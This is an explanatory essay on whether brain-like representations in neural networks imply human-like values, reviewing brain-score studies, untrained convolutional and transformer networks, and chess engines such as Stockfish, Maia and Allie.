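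The final version, in *Nature Communications*, is more careful. It drops "illusions" from its title, and Hadidi and colleagues state that their findings do not imply a failure of the whole field. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had shuffled its splits. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. More recently, Parra (2026) reported in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that correlations between language models and fMRI responses persist after the models' long lists of numbers are compressed into shorter ones. This makes it less likely that the correlations arise merely because there are so many numbers to choose from.

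Even where the link with next-word prediction holds, it doesn't show that the brain learns language by predicting words. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offered another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). To predict words well, a network must learn many features of language, such as what a conversation is about and who did what to whom. A listener needs the same features to answer a question or remember a story. Brains and language models could therefore share these features even if they acquired them for different reasons.

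### Can the scores pick out the right network?

We can check a measure by using it where we already know the answer. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this with people's judgements rather than brain recordings. They used 4.5 million trials in which a person picked the odd one out of three pictures. They fitted 20 vision networks to these judgements, allowing each network a linear transformation of its representations, much as in linear prediction. Then they used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial judgements, with as much randomness as people's judgements contain, and fitted all 20 networks to those from scratch. If the measure works, the network that generated the judgements should predict them best.

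With 4.2 million simulated judgements to learn from, the method identified the network that had generated them in fewer than 80% of the simulations. That is much better than guessing, which would succeed 5% of the time, but few experiments have millions of trials. With 100,000, the method was right less than half the time. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, accuracy levelled off near 70% even with the full 4.2 million. The errors often favoured one version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions.

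Restricting the transformation made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting what people chose. Avitan and Golan caution that this trade-off may be more or less severe for brain recordings. A real experiment is harder than their simulations in one respect, because the human brain that produced the data is not among the candidate networks.

Vision researchers who use brain recordings also have trouble telling networks apart. Höfling and colleagues compared 47 vision networks with fMRI recordings from ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. Networks with quite different architectures, training data and objectives were about equally brain-like. Under linear prediction, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

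The researchers then added a stricter test, based on how closely each visual area resembles each of the others. This profile is much the same from person to person. V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, deals with simple features, while later areas deal with more complex ones, so a network layer that works like V1 should match V1 better than it matches those later areas. None of the networks reproduced the profiles as well as another person's brain did. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn from video and had the highest ordinary scores, did badly on most areas. Under linear prediction, they matched V1 and much later areas about equally well, so they are useful for forecasting brain activity but are poor models of any particular area.

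Höfling and colleagues suggest that middling scores may arise because any system that adapts to the regularities of natural scenes will probably acquire the same general-purpose features, even if it performs its tasks in its own way. They also cite recent evidence that vision networks have kept improving at their tasks without becoming more like the brain. This evidence is in tension with the contravariance principle, according to which harder tasks should force systems to converge. The tasks may still not be hard enough, but at present they seem to allow solutions unlike the brain's.

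Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, are more optimistic about measurement. No two brains are identical, so they propose judging a network by how well it could pass for another member of the species. They find the strictest set of formulas that still maps one animal's brain activity onto another's as accurately as possible, then use the same set to compare brains with networks. They also map in both directions, because predicting a network's activity from a brain's reveals extra content in the network that an ordinary brain score misses.

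The tests used a simulated population of networks, recordings from 31 mice and human fMRI data. Matching individual units was too strict, because it made the same area look different in two individuals. For the human data, ridge regression was best both at matching the same area across people and at distinguishing different areas. Mapping from brains to networks also distinguished networks that had scored the same in the usual direction, from networks to brains. The networks that scored as most brain-like had learned under a constraint that encourages neighbouring units to respond to similar things, as neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex tend to.

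Thobani and colleagues conclude that predicting accurately does not conflict with telling mechanisms apart, which seems to contradict Avitan and Golan. But it may be much easier to distinguish V1 from a later visual area than to distinguish 20 networks after fitting them all to the same judgements. A wider gap between two networks' scores also doesn't guarantee that the higher-scoring network is the better model. The obvious next experiment is to generate artificial brain data from a known network and test whether two-way mapping identifies that network.

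### Pictures that only a network recognises

All of these comparisons use inputs that researchers chose, usually ordinary pictures or sentences, in which many features occur together. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, discusses networks that recognise objects by their texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Because an apple's shape and skin normally appear together, a network that detects only the skin could predict activity in a brain area that responds to the shape.

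In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) got around this by building inputs tailored to each network. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. For example, two different mixtures of wavelengths can look like the same yellow to a person. To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded one layer's response to a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced almost the same response in that layer. The layers after it process the result as if it were the original. When the researchers matched late layers of vision and hearing networks, people often could not recognise the result at all.

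Linear prediction on ordinary photographs would not reveal this. The formula's only input is the network's activity, so it predicts nearly the same brain response to the metamer as to the photograph. A network could have an excellent brain score and still recognize a dog in an image that looks like static to us. This could matter a great deal for a system that acts on its representations, because a network taught to protect dogs might also protect the static.

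### How much of premise 1 survives

The LessWrong review also describes an argument by Guest and Martin (2023) that inferring a shared mechanism from successful prediction is a logical error. A network that works as the brain does will predict brain activity, but so may a network that works in some other way. That is correct, but a high score can still be evidence of a shared mechanism without proving it. As with brain-like structure in general, the strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of networks that work like a brain would get a high score, along with 75% of those that don't. A high score would then multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by only 0.9/0.75 = 1.2. The reanalyses and the tied scores of dissimilar vision networks suggest that networks that don't work like a brain often score high too, though better splits, controls for simple features and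 two-way mapping should each make this less common.

The best-supported part of premise 1 is that networks and brains represent some of the same things. Language models still predict brain activity when researchers hold out whole passages or stories, and much of what they predict appears to concern the meanings of words. This supports Millidge's expectation that a network trained on human text will form concepts that overlap with ours. However, the overlap may be weakest in the areas that matter most to his argument. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that the brain responses language models explained poorly mainly involved social and emotional intelligence and physical common sense. Further training on those themes improved the match. The study used only narrative stories, and its further training used GPT-2 XL, so current models may already do better.

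Brain scores give much weaker support to the claim that the cortex and a language model learn in the same way. The link between next-word prediction and brain activity disappeared in the data that had made it famous. It does appear in larger datasets, but Antonello and Huth's explanation would account for it without a shared learning process.

These experiments did not test the rest of premise 1, that reinforcement learning attaches to a network's concepts as it does to a person's. Participants read sentences, listened to stories, watched videos and compared pictures, but the experiments did not measure what the participants wanted. The researchers mostly compared networks with language and visual areas of the brain rather than the basal ganglia, where Millidge thinks concepts become rewarding.

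## Untrained networks: what architecture settles before learning

When a trained network predicts brain activity, the resemblance could come from its architecture or from what it learned. Researchers can separate the two by testing the network before training, while its weights are still random. The untrained and trained versions have the same layers, connections and operations, so architecture can't account for any difference in how well they predict brain activity. If both predict it equally well, learning wasn't necessary for the match.

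An untrained network has random weights, but engineers choose how widely those weights vary, usually so that a signal keeps about the same strength as it passes from layer to layer. This puts the network in a good state to start learning, though it hasn't learned anything yet.

### What a convolutional network has built in

Most of the evidence comes from vision, and from convolutional networks in particular. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from a small patch of the picture, and units at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. The filter's response at position p is

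y(p) = f(Σ w_k · x(p + k))

where x is the picture, k runs over the points of the patch, and f is the unit's non-linear function. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a colour picture needs only 27 weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour picture would need 150,528. Convolutional networks usually also have pooling steps, which keep only the largest or the average response in each small neighbourhood, so moving an object by a pixel or two often changes little.

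Each filter in a convolutional network responds to small patches of a picture. Even with random weights, it responds to a stripe on the left just as it responds to the same stripe on the right. Neurons in early visual cortex also respond to small patches of what a person sees, so the network shares this feature with the brain before any training.

### Untrained vision networks and the brain

In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) trained one copy of an eight-layer convolutional network to name everyday objects and left another with random weights. They used RSA to compare both copies with fMRI recordings from 15 people who looked at 118 photographs. The untrained copy matched the brain better in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The trained copy was the better match in the inferior temporal cortex (IT),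 a later area important for recognising objects, and in part of the parietal cortex.

The researchers also used magnetoencephalography, which tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The trained network's early layers best matched activity soon after a photograph appeared, and its later layers tended to match later activity. The untrained network showed the reverse order. The architecture alone therefore produced some similarity to the brain, but the layers matched the brain's stages in the right order only after training.

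Training changes the weights even when there is nothing to learn, so Cichy and colleagues trained another copy with shuffled category labels. This copy matched the brain less well in all three areas than the one trained on correct labels, and its layers followed no clear order in time. The improvement in the object areas therefore came from learning real categories rather than from training alone.

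In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University studied how closely architecture alone can make a network resemble the brain. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built three kinds of untrained network: convolutional networks, fully connected networks (in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer), and vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture much as a language model treats words. They then greatly widened each network's last layer, which gave it many more random features, and used linear prediction to compare the networks with recordings from neurons in two monkey visual areas, V4 and IT, and with human fMRI recordings.

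The transformers and fully connected networks predicted brain activity a little better as they grew wider, but the convolutional networks improved far more. Some of the convolutional networks rivalled a trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, at predicting activity in monkey IT. In humans, the best untrained convolutional networks came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in higher ones. The transformers and fully connected networks remained well behind the convolutional networks, even with as many features.

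That last comparison implies that something about convolution helped. Widening a network could make it look more brain-like just by giving the regression more features to choose from, since useless features do little harm. But the other networks had the same advantage and gained much less from it.

ScienceBlog reports two experiments that narrowed down which features of the architecture help untrained convolutional networks predict brain activity. When the researchers scrambled the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a patch, the networks predicted brain activity less well. They also did much worse without their non-linear function, and widening them no longer helped. A fully connected network doesn't use local patches. A vision transformer does, but it can combine information from distant patches in its first layer, so it has to learn much of the emphasis on nearby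 parts of an image that a convolutional network has from the start.

Bonner argued that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changes to architecture alone could not produce brain-like systems. His experiment refutes the claim that brain-likeness always requires training, but training still contributes a good deal to it, especially in the higher areas of the human brain. The untrained networks were also bad at recognising things. When the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to label scenes using the best untrained network's features, it did far worse than the trained AlexNet.

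Other findings on object areas are mixed. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, concluded that architecture contributed more than learned weights to a network's resemblance to IT. A later study, *Neural responses in early, but not late, visual cortex are well predicted*, found that untrained convolutional networks predict responses well only in early visual areas, provided the networks are complex enough. This is closer to what Cichy's and Bonner's teams found in people.

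*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes random-weight networks that matched the brain better than trained image classifiers did, under both regression and RSA. But the researchers found these networks by searching through many architectures for those that matched the brain best, much as evolution selects wiring plans by their results. Because the search used brain data, these networks are weaker evidence about what an architecture provides without learning.

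Passi (2025) trained a random convolutional network on a relatively small sample of pictures, using a simple learning rule that needs no labels, and the network became much better at predicting fMRI responses. Architecture may also matter less after training than before it. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human object cortex, and all nine predicted it well after training and fitting.

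### Why random filters carry information

It may seem odd that random weights produce anything useful. Suppose each weight in a filter is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². Given two patches x and x′, the filter's totals differ by Σ w_i(x_i − x′_i). If we square this difference and average over many random filters, we get

σ² · Σ(x_i − x′_i)²

which is proportional to the squared difference between the patches themselves. Patches that look alike will therefore get similar responses from most filters, and patches that look different will get different ones. No single filter looks for anything in particular, but a few hundred of them together preserve most of the information about which patches resemble each other.

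The non-linear function makes this information easier to use. Without it, several layers of weights would amount to one linear formula, and a regression on a wide layer could fit nothing that a regression on the pixels couldn't. The function makes each random filter respond to some patches and not others, so a readout can add up these responses to draw distinctions that no weighted sum of pixels could. Convolution and pooling make the result less sensitive to exactly where things are.

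Natural pictures also have a lot of structure of their own, such as smooth regions broken by edges. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* compared 20 untrained copies of one convolutional architecture, each with different random weights. Some dimensions of activity (independent ways a layer's response varies from picture to picture) appeared in all 20. Because the networks had learned nothing, the shared dimensions had to come from the architecture and the pictures.

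Random networks can even contain units that look specialised. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites an earlier finding by the same group that a randomly initialised AlexNet can show selectivity for faces. A neuroscientist who found such a unit in a monkey might reasonably guess that it helped the animal to recognise its companions, but the unit in the untrained network doesn't help with any task.

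### Does training make a network less like V1?

Cichy and colleagues found that the untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one, which suggests that learning to recognise objects can make part of a network less brain-like. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, reported another example in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026). He trained a small convolutional network to sort pictures into ten categories, and it reached 75% accuracy. The untrained version scored 10%, the same as guessing. Yet when he compared both with fMRI recordings from three people, the untrained network had an RSA score of 0.053 in V1 and the trained one 0.022.

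Both scores are tiny and can be reached without a network. Describing each picture by a single number, its brightness, gave a score of 0.054. The gap between the two scores also depended on the size of the pictures. Leutenegger had trained the network on pictures 32 pixels wide but tested it on pictures 224 pixels wide. The gap vanished when the test pictures were also 32 pixels wide. In an object-selective area, the trained network was slightly ahead even in the first analysis.

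In November 2026, Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* traced the V1 result to a seemingly minor choice in the analysis. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, and researchers have to decide whether to subtract each voxel's average response before they compare patterns. Suppose three voxels have average responses of 10, 20 and 30. One picture produces the pattern (11, 20, 29) and another produces (9, 20, 31). The correlation between these patterns is exactly 1, so RSA treats the pictures as identical. If we subtract the averages, the patterns become (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). Their correlation is −1, so RSA treats the pictures as maximally different.

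Leutenegger originally put each voxel's responses on a common scale using all the trials in the experiment. But the 720 pictures he analysed came from a single scanning session for each person, so part of that session's average pattern remained in the data. Removing it cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. He also tried 28 combinations of reasonable analysis choices, of which five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 favoured neither.

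He then analysed a second dataset, from eight people viewing natural scenes. With the standard scaling, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Before loading the unscaled data, he predicted that leaving the averages in would give the untrained network an advantage, and it did in all eight people. The averages made the comparison depend mostly on how strongly each picture drove V1 overall. The untrained network's activity varied in a similarly one-dimensional way, which raised its score without making it better at predicting which pictures would produce strong responses.

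Linear prediction avoids this problem because the constant b₀ in each voxel's formula absorbs the voxel's average. With this method, the trained network predicted better than the untrained one in all eight people. But 32 numbers describing the brightness and contrast in different parts of the picture predicted V1 better than either network. In the second dataset, they gave a typical correlation of 0.417, compared with 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one.

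These studies are small and mainly concern one small network. The first dataset had only three people, and under one other measure of distance the untrained network still matched V1 better in that dataset, which Leutenegger could not explain. The correction is still better supported than the original claim, because it rests on more people, a second dataset and a successful prediction. Six larger architectures also matched V1 better when trained, under the second dataset's standard scaling. Leutenegger withdrew another paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), whose main finding was that some learning rules preserve a network's likeness to V1 better than backpropagation does, after he found an error in how the software had handled two of the rules. This is a further reason for caution about such small differences.

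Cichy and colleagues also compared patterns by correlation, so their 2016 result might have a similar explanation, but Leutenegger did not reanalyse their data. An untrained convolutional network seems able to match early visual cortex about as well as some trained ones. It is unclear whether training ever makes the match worse. The evidence that training improves the match in later areas is stronger, because it comes from several groups using different methods.

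### Trained readouts on random networks

An untrained network's outputs are useless because its readout is random too. Researchers can train only the readout to find out what the rest of the network makes possible with random weights.

Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, compared rats with VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. In earlier experiments, rats had learned to tell objects apart from different angles and distances. The researchers showed the network the same objects, blurred to match a rat's poor eyesight and shifted to imitate its head movements. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activity and checked whether the views that were easy or hard for the rats were also easy or hard for the classifier.

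With random weights, the network's accuracy across views in its best layers correlated with the rats' accuracy at about 0.8, as high as for a fully trained VGG-16. The untrained network reached this correlation only in its deepest convolutional layers, while the trained one reached it halfway through its layers. A random fully connected network with the same depth and number of adjustable weights did not reach it, so the match depended on the convolutional design.

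The trained and untrained networks differed on harder tests. When the researchers hid parts of the objects, classifiers on the trained network's final layers reached the rats' accuracy, but those on the untrained network never did. The rats also tended to classify a shape the same way whether it was solid or only an outline, while the untrained network's classifiers were barely more consistent than chance.

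Even on the easier tests, the rats and the untrained network seem to have used different information. Muratore and colleagues worked out which parts of a three-lobed object led to correct answers by varying which parts were visible. The rats relied on the tips of the lobes, while the untrained network's classifiers relied on the bases. The trained network's classifiers did not follow the rats' strategy closely either. So a random network with a trained readout can reproduce how difficult different views are for an animal without using the same features.

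### Random transformers

Max H's example of two transformers, one random and one trained, applies the same test to language. Before training, GPT-2 gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a roughly equal chance of coming next, whatever the prompt. If the chances were exactly equal, its loss would be ln(50,257), or about 10.8. It would respond to both a plea for help and a recipe with a string of unrelated fragments.

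An untrained GPT2-XL has a brain score above zero, though word position and word rate account for nearly all of it. The architecture roughly explains why. A GPT-2 model gives each word in its vocabulary a list of numbers and adds another list for the word's position. At first these lists are random, but the same word always gets the same list. Attention then mixes in information from earlier words. The resulting activity therefore reflects which words have appeared and where, but not what they mean, since "nurse" is no closer to "doctor" than to "teapot" until the model has learned from text.

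Training only the input and output layers of a random transformer lets it do more. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas froze a transformer's inner layers at their random values. They trained only the input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns numbers into token scores. The resulting models could do modular addition (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2), check whether brackets were balanced, and retrieve an item from earlier in the input. They could also handle some aspects of writing text, though not as well as fully trained transformers.

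The random layers must already have contained something that could be used for clock arithmetic, given a suitable code at the input and output. Saying that the network could add before training would be a stretch, because finding that code took many examples of correct sums. But this complicates Max H's example, because although the random and trained transformers behave completely differently, the random one is closer to having some of the trained one's abilities than its output suggests.

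### What architecture contributes

In all of these experiments, architecture makes some things easier to represent than others. Convolution makes it easy to represent a pattern wherever it appears, and attention makes it easy to relate a word to a much earlier one. Researchers call this an inductive bias. It can speed up learning and affect which solution training finds, and it may account for much of the resemblance between convolutional networks and early visual cortex.

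None of this gives a network a goal. An untrained GPT-2 hardly favours any answer over another, so it has no tendency towards honest answers or cruel ones. Training a readout gives the system a consistent tendency, but that tendency comes from the training examples. With VGG-16, the researchers chose which object the classifiers should pick out when they labelled the pictures, and the network's architecture and random weights had no bearing on that choice.

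Architecture could still influence values indirectly, by making some aims easier to learn than others. For example, a model that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next can't hold a grudge between them, and developers might be able to use other constraints like this. But preventing lasting grudges doesn't give the model good motives, and it could still be spiteful within each conversation.

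The comparison also supports Millidge's argument less than it first appears to, because a newborn's brain is not a network with random weights. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that babies' brains already distinguish categories of object at two months, after only a little experience of the world. More importantly, babies are born with drives such as hunger, which have no counterpart in an untrained network, however closely its layers resemble the visual cortex.

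## Chess engines: similar structure with different play, and the reverse

Untrained networks show what architecture determines before learning. To see how much it determines after training, we need trained systems that share a design but behave differently, and systems that perform equally well with different designs. Chess engines include examples of both. Researchers can measure an engine's strength to within a few rating points by having it play thousands of games. They can also check what people do in the same positions, because the website Lichess keeps records of more than a billion games.

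### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine combines search, which works out what could happen next, with evaluation, which estimates who is better off in a position. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, uses a well-known bishop sacrifice to show why it needs both. The two sides have equal material, so someone who judged the position without looking ahead would give White a slight edge. Searching a few moves deep, through the sacrifice and Black's possible replies, shows that White either checkmates or wins material.

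No engine can follow every line to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking five moves ahead for each side produces 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences. So the engine stops at some depth, evaluates the positions it has reached, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will pick its best move:

V(s, d) = the largest value of −V(s′, d − 1) over all legal moves

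Here s is the current position, s′ is the position after a move, and d is the remaining depth. When d reaches zero, V is the evaluation. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with much less work by abandoning lines that can't affect the choice. If one move keeps the game level, and the opponent's first reply to another move wins your queen for nothing, the search can skip the other replies to that second move.

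For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. They gave each piece a value in hundredths of a pawn and added bonuses and penalties for things like an exposed king. This was difficult because strong players often can't explain what they see. Klein writes that when the programmer Stefan Meyer-Kahlen asked a strong player what was wrong with some of his engine's moves, the player could only tell him that you don't play like that.

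### Early and late Stockfish

One of Max H's counterexamples to Millidge paired the first and twentieth versions of Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. Version 19, the latest, came out in September 2026. Early and late versions both use alpha-beta search and evaluate the position at the end of each line.

The evaluation has changed completely. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the main step, in August 2020, when the developers added a neural network as an alternative to the handwritten formula. They had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions searched to a moderate depth, so it learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one. The network is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor because a typical move changes only part of its calculation. The handwritten evaluation remained alongside the network until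 the developers removed it in Stockfish 16.1.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player is rated Δ points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version without it, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Chess.com's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put the whole release about 130 points above version 11. The Stockfish team estimated that version 14 was at least 400 points stronger than version 7, a top engine in 2016. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of 91%. Later announcements report gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, each against the previous whole-numbered version. We can't add these gains up, because an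 engine's lead over its predecessor is often larger than its improvement against other opponents.

Max H was right that two engines can share a plan and differ enormously in ability. But that plan is very general, and a handwritten formula and a neural network don't have the same architecture. A single version of Stockfish searching to different depths is a better example, because its code and evaluation stay the same.

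Neither comparison is evidence about values, since every version plays to win. The 2020 change made Stockfish slightly more like a brain by replacing written rules with a trained network, but its goal stayed the same.

### Would a person have played that?

Engines with similar networks but different training are a sharper example. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, has a convolutional network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. The network started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the game one line at a time. Each exploration, or rollout, follows moves to which the policy gives a high probability or that have turned out well so far. When a rollout reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position,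 and the search uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the same design.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, which adapts this kind of network to predict the moves people play. Maia consists of nine separate networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The bands run from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525. Maia doesn't search. It takes the current position and the previous six moves by each side as input, and plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

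To test it, the researchers took 10,000 new games from each rating band. They discarded the first five moves by each player, which people often play from memory, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. This left about half a million positions per band. For each position, they checked whether the engine chose the move the person had played. They ran the same test on versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths, and on versions of Leela from different stages of its training.

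| Engine | Player rating it matched best | Share of moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early in training | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, later | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela, very strong | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
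| Maia, trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equalled the best accuracy of any Stockfish or Leela version at any rating. Each Maia network was most accurate near the rating it had trained on. Stockfish and Leela weren't tuned to any particular level of play, and one version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

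Maia's 53% match is measured against a maximum below 100%, because people with the same rating choose different moves in the same position and Maia predicts only one. Nobody knows exactly what that maximum is.

Maia and Leela have the same kind of network, so much of the difference in their play comes from their training data. But architecture may matter a little too. The very strong Leela chose the same move as the 1900-level Maia in 63% of positions, though Leela had learned only from its own games and Maia only from people's. Leela agreed with Stockfish at depth 15 in 47% of positions, and it matched people's moves better than Stockfish did. Perhaps a network that learns to judge positions as a whole tends to choose more human moves than a handwritten formula does, but Leela and Stockfish also search differently, which could explain some or all of the gap.

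### Why a weakened engine doesn't play like a weaker person

Websites usually make a chess engine easier to beat by limiting how far it looks ahead, but this doesn't seem to make it play like a weaker person. If it did, shallow searches should predict beginners' moves best and deep searches experts' moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every version of Stockfish predicted strong players' moves better than weak players', and that the deepest searches were generally the best predictors even for weak players. Depths 11, 13 and 15 had almost the same accuracy, although they differed considerably in strength.

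A strong engine can match a weak player's moves more often than a weak engine does. Suppose every position has one best move and ten equally tempting mistakes, and the player finds the best move 60% of the time. A weakened engine also finds it 60% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to the player's. The two agree on the best move in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of positions and on the same mistake in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.6%, or 37.6% in total. An engine that finds the best move 95% of the time would agree with the player in 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 57.2% of positions. To match weak players better than the strong engine does, a weak engine has to make the same mistakes they do. Real results don't always fit this pattern, since Stockfish matched people more often at depth 1 than at depth 5.

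An engine with a shallow search examines the next few moves thoroughly and nothing beyond them. Klein suspects that people jump back and forth between ideas, forget moves they meant to consider, fix on one line and then decide by instinct. A beginner might plan a six-move attack and miss that the opponent can take a rook immediately. Stockfish with a two-move search could not plan that attack, but it would still avoid losing the rook.

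Stopping Leela's training early doesn't make it play like a human beginner either. Its early versions are still close to their random starting weights, so they make mistakes that no beginner would make. A child who has just learned the rules already knows that queens are worth protecting and has some idea of what a threat is.

Human mistakes are regular enough for a network to learn them. Maia was better than Leela at predicting human moves of almost every quality, including blunders. In a separate experiment, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict whether a person was about to make a move that would cut their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network clearly beat simpler methods.

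### Adding search to a human-like engine

Search makes chess engines stronger, but giving Maia just ten rollouts per move made it match human players' moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often. This suggests that its networks had captured players' first impressions, and that calculating from those impressions led to moves most of the players would not have found.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result with an engine called Allie. Allie is a transformer that processes a game as a language model processes a sentence, with moves in place of words. The researchers started most of its weights from GPT-2, a model of written language, then trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. It receives both players' ratings and predicts the next move, how long the person will think about it, and who will win.

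Allie's top choice matched the human move 55.7% of the time. On the same games, Maia scored 51.6%, using whichever of its networks was closest to the players' rating. GPT-3.5, a general language model, scored 53.7%, though as far as the researchers knew, OpenAI had not trained it specifically to play chess. Maia is a convolutional network, while Allie and GPT-3.5 are transformers, so quite different architectures can learn to play like humans if their training includes human games.

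Zhang and colleagues then added a search that does more work on moves where a person would think longer. If Allie predicts that a person would think for t seconds, it runs c × t rollouts, with c chosen so that the average is 50. The match rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, the same as with a constant 50 rollouts. But the adaptive search did improve the match for players rated 2300 and above. Very strong players presumably calculate more accurately, so an engine needs to calculate to predict their moves.

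Search therefore doesn't always make play less human. It hurt Maia at the ratings where McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested it, but helped Allie with experts. The two engines differ in their networks, training data and search settings, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

The effect on strength was much larger. Allie played thousands of games against volunteers on Lichess. Without search, it performed at a rating of 2136 against opponents rated around 2500, or 2260 when it always played the move it predicted was most likely for a player of that level. With adaptive search, it performed at 2528, about the strength of a grandmaster, so training only on data from people did not limit it to the level of an average player. An extra 50 rollouts per move made Allie hundreds of points stronger against experts but changed how often its moves matched people's overall by only 0.2 percentage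 points. Move matching counts every position equally, even though play in a single position can decide a game.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaces the original nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts such a model to an individual player using far fewer games than earlier methods needed.

### Equal strength by different means

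Chess also provides the reverse case, in which systems with different structures reach similar strength. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips and scored them with a formula people had designed. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but evaluated them with a trained network. Kasparov examined far fewer than any of these engines, and relied on decades of experience to choose which to examine.

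Kasparov understood chess better than almost anyone, yet he twice misjudged the process behind Deep Blue's moves in their 1997 match. In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a pawn to improve the placement of its pieces. Kasparov thought no computer would do this and hinted that a person had intervened. As Klein recounts, he later admitted he was wrong, and even some commercial engines from 1997 found the move. After another puzzling move, Kasparov's team concluded that Deep Blue must have seen a checkmate at least 20 moves ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, attributed that move to a bug.

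Many different mechanisms can produce winning chess, an example of what philosophers call multiple realisation. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different nervous system. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in *Special Sciences* (1974), using the example of money. Coins, banknotes and cheques can all pay a debt, but they share no physical property that explains why.

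Whether we count two mechanisms as different depends on how closely we look. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised this objection to multiple realisation in 1999, arguing that its defenders tend to describe mental states broadly and brain states in fine detail. Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Kasparov all looked ahead and judged positions, so described broadly, they used the same method. But at the level of individual neurons, no two grandmasters are alike either. Behaviour raises the same problem, because the strong Leela and Stockfish can both win, yet they disagreed on more than half of the moves in the Maia experiment.

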